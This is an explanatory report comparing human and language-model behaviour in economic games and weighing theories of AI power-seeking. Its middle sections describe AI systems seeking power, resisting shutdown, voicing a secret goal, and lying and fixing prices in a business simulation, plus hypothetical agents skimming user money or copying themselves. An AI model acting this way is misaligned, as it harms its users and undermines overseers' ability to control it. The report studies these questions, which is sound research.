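# Which human social motives language models inherit: evidence from economic games, training comparisons and tests of power-seeking

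## The games, the human results and the models being tested

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from an enormous number of examples, nearly all written by people. Those examples record how people share, bargain, keep promises, take revenge and compete for rank. Economists and computer scientists have therefore begun to ask whether language models pick up the social motives of the people who wrote their training text, and if so, which ones. They mainly use a few simple games that experimental economists have used for decades to measure such motives in human volunteers. Each game sets the payoff for every choice, so an experimenter can measure in dollars or points how much a player gives up to help or hurt someone else. Economists use the term social preference for this willingness to give up some of one's own payoff to change what others get.

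The question also matters for AI safety. Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to seek power, but they disagree about why. A model might absorb the desire for power as a character trait from human writing, or seeking power might be a strategy that any capable system with goals would discover. Knowing which human motives models reproduce can help distinguish these explanations.

### Five games

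The dictator game is the simplest. An experimenter gives one player, the dictator, $10. The dictator decides how much to keep and how much to give to a second player, who starts with nothing. The recipient cannot refuse, retaliate or return the favour, so economists treat the gift as a measure of plain generosity.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split $10 with a responder. If the responder accepts, both receive their shares, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who rejects $2 gives up $2 to deny the proposer $8, so the responder's choice measures how much a person will sacrifice rather than accept an unfair split. The proposer's offer is harder to interpret because it mixes fairness with fear of rejection, so researchers like to compare it with the same person's gift in a dictator game, where the recipient can't reject it.

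The trust game, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995, has two steps. Both players start with $10. The sender passes any part of their $10 to the receiver, and the experimenter triples it. The receiver then returns any amount they like. If the sender passes $5, the receiver gets $15. If the receiver then returns $7.50, the sender finishes with $12.50 and the receiver with $17.50. The amount sent measures trust, and the amount returned measures trustworthiness, which economists often take as a sign of reciprocity, the habit of answering kind acts with kindness and unkind acts with harm.

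That reading of the second step is only partly right, because a receiver might return money out of kindness, regardless of what the sender did. James Cox tested this in 2004 by having people play dictator games alongside the trust game, since a dictator can't expect anything back and has no favour to repay. In *Cultures of Kindness*, Johnson and Mislin review this work and a similar experiment by Nava Ashraf and colleagues, and conclude that senders act mainly in expectation of a return and receivers mainly out of kindness. In the Ashraf experiment, a receiver's unconditional kindness had roughly ten times the effect of reciprocity. The evidence is not entirely settled, because a 2026 replication confirmed one of Cox's findings but not a second, according to FORRT's *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts.

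In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) uses payoffs that are common in the literature. Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), yet two defectors end up worse off than two cooperators. Economists use the game to measure willingness to cooperate when defecting would earn more.

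The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. Four players receive 20 tokens each, and each decides how many to put in a common pot. For every token in the pot, the experimenter pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including the one who gave it. Giving a token therefore leaves the giver 0.6 tokens worse off, while the group as a whole receives 1.6. If everyone gives everything, each player ends with 32 tokens, and if nobody gives, each keeps 20. Players are tempted to free-ride because a player who keeps all 20 while the other three give everything finishes with 44, and the three contributors get 24 each. Giving in this game measures cooperation with a group, though it also reflects what a player expects the others to do.

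### What people do in these games

Many people pass up money in each of the five games. The best summaries of how much they pass up come from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments.

*From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) cites an analysis of more than 3,500 dictators in the dictator game, who gave away 30.8% of their money on average. All of them had correctly answered a question about which choice would earn them the most money, so confusion does not explain the gifts. Rather few gave close to the average, because gifts cluster at nothing and exactly half.

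*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. Rejections became rarer as the sum at stake grew. Responders' behaviour differed across regions of the world, but proposers' behaviour did not. Dictators give about 31%, and the gap between that and the 40% that proposers offer roughly measures how much of an offer is due to prudence. Prudence does not explain the whole offer, however, because Capraro and colleagues point to experiments in which proposers offered more than they believed they needed to.

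Trust games have been especially popular. The working paper by Johnson and Mislin covers 84 replications in 29 countries. On average, senders passed 51% of their money and receivers returned 36.5% of the tripled sum. At that rate, a sender who passes $5 gets back about $5.50, so trusting a stranger roughly breaks even. The journal version, *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011), nearly doubled the sample to 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants, and senders in this larger set passed 50% on average. *The determinants of trust*, which used representative samples in six rich countries instead of the usual students, found somewhat more trust (60% sent) and similar trustworthiness (34% returned, or 37% when the sender had passed half).

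The human cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma is harder to establish. Affonso gives a figure of about 37% from meta-analyses of one-shot games, in which two strangers play only once. The largest of these is Mengel (2018), *Risk and Temptation*, which pooled 96 studies with over 3,500 participants. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reproduces Mengel's regression for one-shot games, where 0.370 appears as the constant rather than as an average. The constant is the cooperation rate the equation would give for a game with no risk in cooperating, no temptation to cheat and no gain from mutual cooperation. For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same equation predicts about 31%.

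Gächter and colleagues also ran their own experiments, with eight sets of payoffs. Cooperation ranged from 28% to 49% among British students and from 40% to 64% among workers on an online platform. On average, the students cooperated in 2.96 of the eight games, or 37%. In the game whose payoffs were closest in proportion to 5, 3, 1 and 0, the rate was 38% for students and 40% and 53% in two online samples. So 37% is a reasonable figure for students but probably too low for a broader public. Across all of these experiments, the most consistent influence on cooperation was how much more mutual cooperation paid than mutual defection.

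The 37% figure is also hard to compare with results from language models because it is a one-shot rate. Affonso compares it with the cooperation rates of 25 models, which ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, but those models played ten rounds against the same opponent. In repeated play, even a selfish player may well cooperate in one round so that the opponent will cooperate in the next, so the two kinds of rate are not directly comparable.

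This report has only one figure for public goods games, an average contribution of 37.7% of the endowment, cited by Affonso. In the four-player example, that would be about 7.5 of each player's 20 tokens. If everyone contributed that much, each player would finish with about 24.5 tokens, compared with 32 if everyone contributed everything.

All of these baselines change with the wording of the instructions, and Capraro and colleagues collect a good deal of evidence for this. People cooperate at different rates in the same prisoner's dilemma depending on whether the experimenter calls it "the community game" or "the Wall Street game". Responders turn down more ultimatum offers when the instructions call this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they call it "reducing the proposer's payoff", although the money is the same.

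Adding an option can have a similar effect. John List ran a dictator game in 2007 in which about 70% of dictators gave something, most commonly $2.50. When List also allowed dictators to take $1 from the other player, the most common choice became giving nothing, even though only 20% took the dollar. FORRT's *Dictator games* records a later recheck of the main pool of dictator experiments, which confirmed that a taking option lowers giving. A rule based only on final payoffs can't explain this, because dictators could give $2.50 in both versions. Language models have only the words of the game to respond to, without the real money that human players have in front of them.

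### A formula for being behind and being ahead

To compare players across games, economists fit a formula to their choices. The one that recurs most in work on language models comes from Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who published it in 1999. It assigns each outcome a utility, meaning a score such that the player picks the outcome with the highest one. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, apply the two-player version to language models. For a player who receives x while the other player receives y, it reads:

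U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The first term is the player's own payoff. The second subtracts alpha (α) times the amount by which the player is behind, and the third subtracts beta (β) times the amount by which the player is ahead. Alpha measures aversion to being behind, which economists often call envy, and beta measures aversion to being ahead, which they often call guilt. A player with both set to zero cares only about their own payoff. With two players, only one penalty can apply at a time. With more than two, the formula averages the gaps over all the other players.

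Fehr and Schmidt assumed that beta is never larger than alpha, so nobody minds being ahead more than being behind. They also kept beta below 1, because a player with a higher value would be happier giving all their money away. Finally, they ruled out negative values of beta, which would describe someone who enjoys being ahead. Capraro and colleagues note that Fehr and Schmidt made this last assumption for simplicity and believed that such people exist.

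The formula turns a responder's behaviour in the ultimatum game into an estimate of alpha. Let the whole sum be 1 and the offer be a share s, less than half. If the responder accepts, they receive s and the proposer receives 1 − s, so the responder is behind by 1 − 2s and the utility is s − α(1 − 2s). If the responder rejects, both players get nothing and the utility is zero. Rejecting is better when s − α(1 − 2s) is less than zero, which rearranges to:

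s < α / (1 + 2α)

A responder with an alpha of zero accepts any offer. With an alpha of 0.5, the responder rejects offers below a quarter of the money. With an alpha of 1, the threshold is a third, so the responder would refuse $3 out of $10 but accept $3.50. The threshold stays below one half however large alpha becomes, because an equal split leaves no inequality to resent.

A similar calculation links the dictator game to beta. A dictator who keeps a share k of at least half is ahead by 2k − 1, and so has a utility of k − β(2k − 1). Giving away one more dollar costs the dictator a dollar but narrows the gap by two, because the recipient gains that dollar. Giving is therefore worthwhile if beta exceeds 0.5, and it continues until the shares are equal. Giving more than half would cost more money and add the alpha penalty for being behind. A dictator with a beta below 0.5 keeps everything.

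This fits the two clusters in the human data rather well, but it does not fit the dictators who give $2 or $3 out of $10. Their choices are consistent with the formula only if beta is exactly 0.5.

Researchers can use estimates of the two numbers to predict behaviour in other games. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who expects the other to cooperate gets a utility of 3 from cooperating and 5 − 5β from defecting, so they cooperate if beta exceeds 0.4. A player who expects the other to defect will always defect, because cooperating would earn them nothing and leave them five points behind. In the public goods game, suppose the other three players all give the same amount. Giving one token less than they do gains a player 0.6 and puts that player one token ahead of everyone else, so matching the others is worthwhile only if beta exceeds 0.6. A player with a beta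 of 0.55 would share equally as a dictator and cooperate with a cooperator but free-ride on a group, so different behaviour in different games need not mean that a player is inconsistent.

The formula includes only the gaps between payoffs, but a responder who rejects $2 might be reacting to an insult. David Levine's 1998 model captures something like this by letting the weight a player puts on another's payoff depend on how generous that other person is. The responder might also reject the offer out of spite, giving up money to lower the proposer's payoff without enforcing any norm or correcting any disadvantage. A single rejection is not enough to tell which of these motives the responder had.

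Some people also care more about the total payoff than about equality. In 2002, Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin tested several rules for explaining people's choices in dictator-style games. Pure self-interest could account for 68% of the choices, aversion to inequality for 75%, and a preference for raising everyone's payoffs, including one's own, for 97%. In a large experiment by Jonathan Chapman and colleagues, eight standard measures of social preferences fell into three virtually unrelated groups: altruism, punishment and inequity aversion.

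### The models, and what "motive" means for them

Language models learn to predict the next word in a passage. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the training software adjusts the model to make the actual next word more likely. (Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters.) A model with only this training is a base model, and it will produce a likely continuation of any text it receives, including a dialogue between two selfish characters. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers typically train the model on examples of good answers, then reinforce responses that human raters or automatic checks score highly. A reasoning model is further trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The familiar chatbots have all gone through post-training, so a chatbot's generous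 choice might reflect human writing, the developer's later training, or both.

To run one of these games with a model, the researcher writes out the rules and the current situation as text, and the model replies with a choice. Because a model's answers can vary by chance, Ross and colleagues put each situation to each model 100 times and studied the spread of answers. They first checked whether each model could work out how much each player would receive, and three of their nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, failed this check for the ultimatum game. Affonso labelled the options with arbitrary letters such as J and F, so that the word "cooperate" would not reveal the game. In repeated games, Affonso also supplied the full history of play before each choice.

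In these experiments, a motive such as envy, guilt or generosity is a stable pattern of choice. A player has an aversion to being behind if it regularly gives up payoff to avoid being behind, across different sums, wordings and opponents. A model that rejects a low offer once, under one wording, has not yet shown a motive. Economists already treat people this way. They infer alpha from the offers a person refuses, without asking how it felt to refuse them, and the value is useful so far as it predicts what the same person will do next. Leng and Yuan (2023) take the same approach to language models in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*. They treat terms such as self-interest and reciprocity as labels for statistical regularities that come from training, without implying intentions or consciousness. The games cannot show whether a language model feels anything when it turns down $2.

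## Two explanations of where power-seeking would come from, and what each predicts

People can want power for itself (a terminal motive) or because it helps them get something else (an instrumental motive). The two main explanations of power-seeking in AI differ over which kind to expect. On the instrumental-convergence account, capable systems with goals would seek power because it helps with almost any goal, largely regardless of their training text. On the persona-inheritance account, a language model's motives come from the characters in its training text, and post-training selects among them. A desire for power would then be a character trait, like generosity or envy.

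### Power as a means to almost any goal

Stephen Omohundro made an early version of the instrumental argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in 2012. The argument is about agents, meaning systems that pursue goals. Some things, such as staying in operation, holding resources and having better technology, raise the chance of achieving nearly any goal. An agent that plans well will therefore try to stay switched on and gather resources, even if its final goal is as harmless as curing a disease or making paperclips. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, imagined an agent with the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. The agent turns the whole planet, people included, into computing equipment to help with the proof, without hating people or wanting to rule them.

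Sceptics thought that stories like this projected human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to clarify the dispute with mathematics. They describe the world as a set of states between which an agent moves, and a reward function gives the agent a score for each state. They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there onwards, where the average runs over many possible reward functions:

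Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total reward the agent would collect from state s by following the best possible plan. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent gets no matter what it does next. Gamma (γ) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front turns the total into an amount per step.

Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of a single random number, 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states will pick the better one, so its power is the average of the larger of two random numbers, 2/3. With ten states to choose from, its power would be 10/11, so power in this sense depends largely on how many options an agent has.

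The main theorem compares two actions. If the options that follow one include a copy of the options that follow the other, the action with more options is optimal for "most" reward functions. Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking a reward function, listing every way of rearranging its scores among the states, and counting how many rearrangements favour each action.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a small example from the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the player can be killed by a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Scores of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. A fruit gets the highest score in four of the six, so most assignments favour staying alive.

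The 2019 theorems assume a finite number of states and an agent that can observe all of its surroundings and always acts optimally. Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimal action and found the same tendency in any decision procedure that is "retargetable", which roughly means that someone could redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one by rearranging its settings. An agent that chooses at random qualifies, since it avoids the ghost two times in three, but an agent that always runs into the ghost, whatever its settings, does not.

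Neither set of theorems shows that real AI systems will seek power. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible, and they only conjecture that agents would gather resources at the expense of others. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that training may eventually produce real agents that seek power over humans, though they describe much of their reasoning as speculative. They also caution that an agent trained with a reward will not necessarily pursue that reward. Turner has since called the earlier focus on optimal agents misleading.

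### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful but objects to Bostrom's inference that most intelligent agents would pursue it because it would help with most goals. Money would help most people with their goals, but most would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law. The feared outcome requires an even stronger claim, that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

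Thorstad's bank example connects this debate to the economic games, because part of what restrains the would-be robber is a social preference of the kind that the dictator game measures. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published a theorem in 2015 that quantifies the same trade-off. They divide the universe into regions and let an agent care about what happens in one of them, up to a maximum amount c. If the agent can gain more than c elsewhere by stripping that region of resources, it will do so. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that designers choose how much weight an agent gives to the region where humans live, and would naturally make it large. The theorem gives no reason to expect them to fail. If Thorstad is right, it matters a good deal how much a model will give up for others, and whether it still helps them when it must give up more.

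Thorstad also objects that Turner and colleagues define power in their theorems as the ability to achieve goals, so an agent that gathers it might be planning to benefit humanity. Thorstad adds that keeping one's options open is different from disempowering other people, and might even be a reason not to disempower them, since, as the philosopher Dmitri Gallow points out in work Thorstad cites, an agent without humans around would have fewer others to interact with.

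Another objection uses a thought experiment. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, and where all it can do is count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options available everywhere else, so by the theorem most reward functions favour going there. A defender might accept this, but then designers have an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. The defender might instead say that a sensible agent would treat all that sheep-counting as a single option. That is plausible, but then we can't infer what an agent will prefer from the number of states, and the fact that shutdown is a single state is no longer much evidence that agents will avoid it.

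Thorstad also questions why rearrangements of a reward function should matter. Suppose an agent scores shutdown at 3 and each of seven other states at 2 or less. Seven in eight rearrangements of those scores would give the 3 to a different state, but the agent acts on the scores it has. The rearrangements would matter only if slightly different training could easily have produced them. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, but the number of possible crimes does not make any of them more likely.

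These objections seem right about the theorems. Counting rearrangements gives the odds of power-seeking only if training picks among them roughly at random, and developers train models specifically so that the choice isn't random.

Thorstad is less convincing on whether a model's moral understanding would keep it safe. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a refusal in conversation shows only that a model can recognise what is wrong with a plan, and it may still act badly while working on a task. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists deception, blackmail, scheming and cheating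 among the behaviours AI systems have already shown.

### Power-seeking as a lesson from training

Another version of the instrumental argument starts from how developers train AI systems, and it partly answers Thorstad's question about where dangerous values would come from. Amodei describes this version without endorsing it. Developers train a model on many kinds of tasks, such as writing an app, proving a theorem and designing a drug. Gaining power or resources helps with many of them, so the model may develop an ingrained tendency to seek power, or a general way of reasoning about new tasks that regularly leads it to seek power as a means. It would then treat the real world as one more task. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue similarly in a position paper that systems trained like today's most capable models could learn goals that carry over beyond their training tasks and could pursue those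 goals by seeking power.

Amodei thinks that people who treat this outcome as inevitable have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. Predictions about what a model will learn from millions of training environments have often turned out wrong. People who make this argument also assume that a model will pursue a single, coherent, narrow goal. He thinks models are psychologically much more complex, because they inherit a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text.

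A more moderate worry remains, which is that models develop strange behaviours for many reasons and some of these will be persistent and destructive. A model trained on many science fiction stories in which AI systems rebel might come to expect AI systems to do so. It might also take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humanity deserves to die for the way it treats animals. Amodei adds that power-seeking could itself be part of a persona, a character with traits and goals that a model can simulate because its training text contains such characters. Some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than whatever the mastermind is trying to achieve, and a model could acquire the same preference.

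### Motives as character traits

A month after Amodei's essay, three Anthropic researchers published a fuller account of personas, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). They argue that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots, because it has to predict what they will say and do. They also argue that post-training then refines one character, the assistant, and that users mostly interact with that character. They acknowledge that others had the idea before them.

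A story that a base model helped to write illustrates the first claim. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, not knowing that he has been pursuing the same job for months. David puts ambition before friendship and gives her a lukewarm reference. A model that can write this plausibly must in some way represent what David wants. So even a base model can reproduce ambition, along with whatever else human characters feel.

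To predict the effects of post-training, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give the answer developers are rewarding. They expect the assistant to become more like that character in other respects. In one experiment they cite, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also began to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century. The model had apparently learned to answer as someone from that period.

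Marks and colleagues also started a reply from Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, with a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, and let the model finish the sentence. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips. They think it extremely unlikely that anything in post-training encouraged this goal. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover, so the model probably took a plausible secret from writing about AI in its training text. This makes the two accounts harder to compare, because the training text now includes the instrumental argument and stories based on it, and a model could act them out without having reached their conclusions by itself.

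Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour in AI to come from familiar human traits such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia or resentment, and they consider alien drives less likely. They also expect that developers could reduce the danger by giving models better characters to learn from. Some causal evidence supports this. They cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which including more descriptions of AI systems behaving badly in the text for a model's first stage of training produced a worse assistant, and including more descriptions of good behaviour produced a better one.

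### How much the personas explain

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They describe a range of views about where a model's goal-directed behaviour comes from. At one end, the language model is like an operating system that runs a simulation and has no goals of its own, so all the goals belong to the simulated assistant. At the other end, the language model is a shoggoth, an alien creature that wears the assistant as a mask. It has inscrutable goals and could in principle take the mask off to pursue them. They also describe a "router" in the middle of the range, a fairly simple mechanism that selects which persona to use at any moment.

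Some of the reported evidence counts against a strong shoggoth view. Outside a conversation, a post-trained model mostly continues text as a base model would. Given a bare request for a poem about cats, without the usual dialogue format, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file. A creature with its own goals would presumably have them outside conversations too.

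A coin-flip test points the other way. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message promising Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it tends to prefer if a coin landed heads, and one it tends to avoid if the coin landed tails. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue it. The model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Over 50 variants of the test, the post-trained model gave a higher probability to the result that led to the preferred task, while the base model usually gave each result about even odds. The assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that was supposed to be the user's. The language model may have acquired preferences of its own, or the assistant's traits may have carried over to the other characters the model simulates.

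Goals can arise without personas. Neural networks that started from random settings have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without training on any human games. Marks and colleagues accept that much larger amounts of post-training could produce such goals in language models. They add that post-training grew substantially during 2025 and that they did not find their account any less useful. This is their impression rather than a measurement, and they work on the models in question.

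Critics have also asked whether the account can explain any result after the fact. One cited emergent misalignment, the finding that models trained to write insecure code may become malicious in other ways. Marks and colleagues explain it by saying that malicious characters write such code. The critic argued that if the models had stayed friendly, Marks and colleagues could have said that most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who know no better. One of the three researchers replied that the flaws in the training examples looked gratuitous, and that the account concerns only the direction of change. Such examples should make malice more common, even if it stays rare. The researcher also pointed to the bird names, where an opposite result would have been very hard to present as a success. The critic agreed that this example was harder to explain away.

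This reply means some of the evidence still counts, but predictions made in advance would count for more. The difficulty is greater for social motives, because human writing describes both selfless and tyrannical people, so any behaviour in an economic game will match somebody. To test the account properly, researchers have to establish the persona first, either by watching the model in other situations or by changing its training text, and then predict what it will do. The experiment by Tice and colleagues comes fairly close to this.

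### Trained habits and direct rewards

Alex Turner, the lead author of the theorems, more recently described a case between the two accounts in *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*. Turner again starts from the premise that developers train AI agents to complete tasks reliably and that many tasks involve gaining resources or control. Training reinforces whatever the agent did when it succeeded, so it repeatedly reinforces gaining power. Eventually the agent may seek power for its own sake.

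In Turner's rather mundane examples, an agent reserves more computing time than it needs "just in case", or skims a little of its user's money into its own account. The agent has no plan to take over the world and may even care about its user. A stronger habit might lead it to copy itself to another computer, with the excuse that this will help it serve the user better.

Something similar has already happened with a simple game-playing agent. Thorstad describes how researchers trained it to open chests with keys, and it also learned to value collecting keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that a language model would do this, because any current model can explain why it is a mistake. But people can also explain why their bad habits are mistakes, so this ability alone is not very reassuring.

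One reader objected that Turner's idea still sounds instrumental, since the agent would be overusing a strategy that has often worked. Turner's post, however, treats the preference for power as something agents might have in addition to any instrumental drives. The disagreement is partly about words, and the behaviour would be distinctive in either case. The agent would start seeking power because it is useful, as in the instrumental account, but would continue where it is useless, as an agent with a power-seeking character trait would. It could develop this habit without ever having read about an ambitious person.

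Developers also create motives directly by rewarding certain behaviour. They train assistants to be helpful and polite, and a chatbot that gives away half of its $10 in the dictator game may be carrying over that training. Rewards can also make a system as a whole behave as if it had an aim that none of its personas has. Marks and colleagues imagine a company that rewards a model for keeping users engaged. The model might learn to switch between personas until it finds one that holds a particular user's attention.

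### Results that would separate the accounts

Games in which kindness earns nothing are the simplest test of whether a social motive is terminal. A model that regularly gives money away in a dictator game, or turns down $2 in a one-off ultimatum game, is responding to something other than its own payoff. However, a model that recognises the game as a test might give money away to win the experimenter's approval, which would make its kindness instrumental.

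The last round of a repeated game is useful for a similar reason. Suppose a player faces ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, against an opponent who cooperates first and then copies the player's previous move. A player who knows all this and cares only about points should cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 27 + 5 = 32 points. Cooperating throughout earns 30, and defecting throughout earns 14. A selfish player and a kind one therefore behave identically until the last round, and an average over all ten rounds almost completely hides the difference between them. If a model still cooperates in a round that it knows is the last, and can work out the payoffs, this suggests a terminal motive.

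To test whether a model seeks power, researchers can give it a task and offer it extra control, perhaps over a budget or other agents. They can vary whether the extra control helps with the task or makes no difference. They can also change how the model's character is described while keeping the task the same, and compare models at different stages of training. The table shows what each explanation would predict if it alone were entirely correct.

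| Test | Instrumental reasoning | Inherited persona | Trained habit | Direct reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra control does nothing for the task | Leaves it alone | Takes it, if the character is ambitious | Often takes it, especially in tasks like those in training | Takes it only if developers rewarded something similar |
| Extra control helps, but the price rises | Stops when the cost exceeds the benefit | May pay more than it is worth | May pay more than it is worth | Depends on what developers rewarded |
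| New description of the model's character, same task | Little change | Large change | Little change | Little change, unless developers rewarded playing along |
| Base model, before post-training | Only where the text describes someone planning | Present wherever the text calls for an ambitious character | Absent | Absent |
| More training on long, practical tasks | Grows as planning improves | No particular reason to grow | Grows | Grows only if those tasks reward it |
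| Vanity, resentment or spite alongside it | No | Likely | No | No |

Turner predicts that if power-seeking comes from trained habits, agents should be easier to steer towards seeking power than towards other goals. They should also seek power in unfamiliar situations, but in ways that do not add up to any larger plan. Turner admits that these predictions are vague.

The most informative result would be for a model to take control it has no use for. This would count against pure instrumental reasoning if the model understood that the control was useless. An agent that is uncertain about its future tasks might reasonably keep some resources in reserve, so the experimenter has to make clear that no more tasks will follow. Even then, the result would not show that the trait came from human writing, because a trained habit would look much the same. Comparisons with the base model and with changed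 character descriptions help to distinguish these two sources.

Many results would fit both of the main accounts. Instrumental reasoning predicts that a model will take power only where power helps with its task, but a simulated character who is a competent strategist would do the same. Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to run a business for maximum profit, fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations to cut its costs. The lies served its assigned goal, but a ruthless businessman in a novel would also tell them.

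Resistance to shutdown also fits both explanations. An agent cannot finish its task after it is switched off, and a model imitating the rebellious computers of science fiction would resist being switched off too. A model that never seeks power would not settle the question either, since it may have had no use for power or may be simulating a character who does not want any. Both explanations can also be true of the same system. A persona could supply the goal, and ordinary planning could then lead the system to seek power to reach it.

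## Fairness and generosity when dividing money

In early experiments, language models looked fairer than people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists several of these experiments. In a 2023 experiment by Brookins and DeBacker, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 split money more fairly than people do in the dictator game. In 2024, Mei and colleagues compared GPT models with 88,595 human players and found that the models showed more concern for the other player than the humans did. Later experiments cover many more models, with much more varied results. Some models offer almost nothing, several offer exactly half, and a few offer more than half, which people rarely do.

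### Six models in the ultimatum game

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models play the ultimatum game for $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The prompt described the other player as either a person or another AI model, and the model either played for itself or advised a human user. As the responder, it named the lowest share it would accept. Araujo and Uhlig ran each combination 50 times with each model.

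They expected to see two patterns. In "Spock mode", which they named after the logical officer in *Star Trek*, a model tries to earn as much as it can, so it offers very little and accepts almost anything. In "human mode", it makes fair offers and rejects low ones. They also found a third pattern, "altruistic mode", in which a model gives away considerably more than half. The table shows each model's averages over all stakes and opponents. (The B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.)

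| Model | Average offer | Lowest share accepted, on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

GPT-5 mini comes closest to pure payoff maximisation in both roles. The larger Llama's human-like figure of 44% is an average of two very different behaviours. The model offered about 92% when it played for itself against another AI for $10, but recommended about 20% when it advised a person in the same position.

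The DeepSeek model's offers depended mainly on who would receive them. When it played for itself, it offered a human about half at every stake, but its offers to another AI fell from 54% of $10 to about 6% of $10,000. Most of the models became less generous as the stakes rose, though GPT-5 mini's offers did not change and Gemma's went up.

The models' offers did not always match what they demanded as responders. The DeepSeek model advised people facing an AI to offer it about 10%. But when it was the AI responder facing a human, it demanded about 27% of $10, and more than 10% at every other stake. If a user followed its advice against another copy of the model, the copy would reject the offer every time and the user would get nothing.

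### When the other player cannot refuse

An ultimatum offer reflects both fairness and caution, but a dictator has no reason to be cautious because the recipient cannot reject the split. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes a common theory that dictators give anyway because they feel uncomfortable when they fall short of a social norm of sharing equally. A player motivated only by caution would make a reasonable ultimatum offer but give nothing as a dictator, while one motivated only by generosity would give about the same in both games.

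Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, made this comparison with ten models. They copied the instructions from a 2011 ultimatum experiment by Andersen and colleagues in villages in northeast India, where the largest pot, 20,000 rupees, was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. They used the four original stakes, which started at 20 rupees, and added one of 200,000. For the dictator game they changed the instructions as little as possible. Two of their labels appear to be wrong, because the model identifiers in their appendix show that "GPT-5.1" was GPT-5 and "Opus 4.1" was Claude Opus 4.5. The table uses the corrected names and gives averages over the four original stakes.

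| Model | Given as dictator | Offered in the ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 31% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 23% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 37% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 2% |
| People (Andersen and colleagues) | not tested | 19% |

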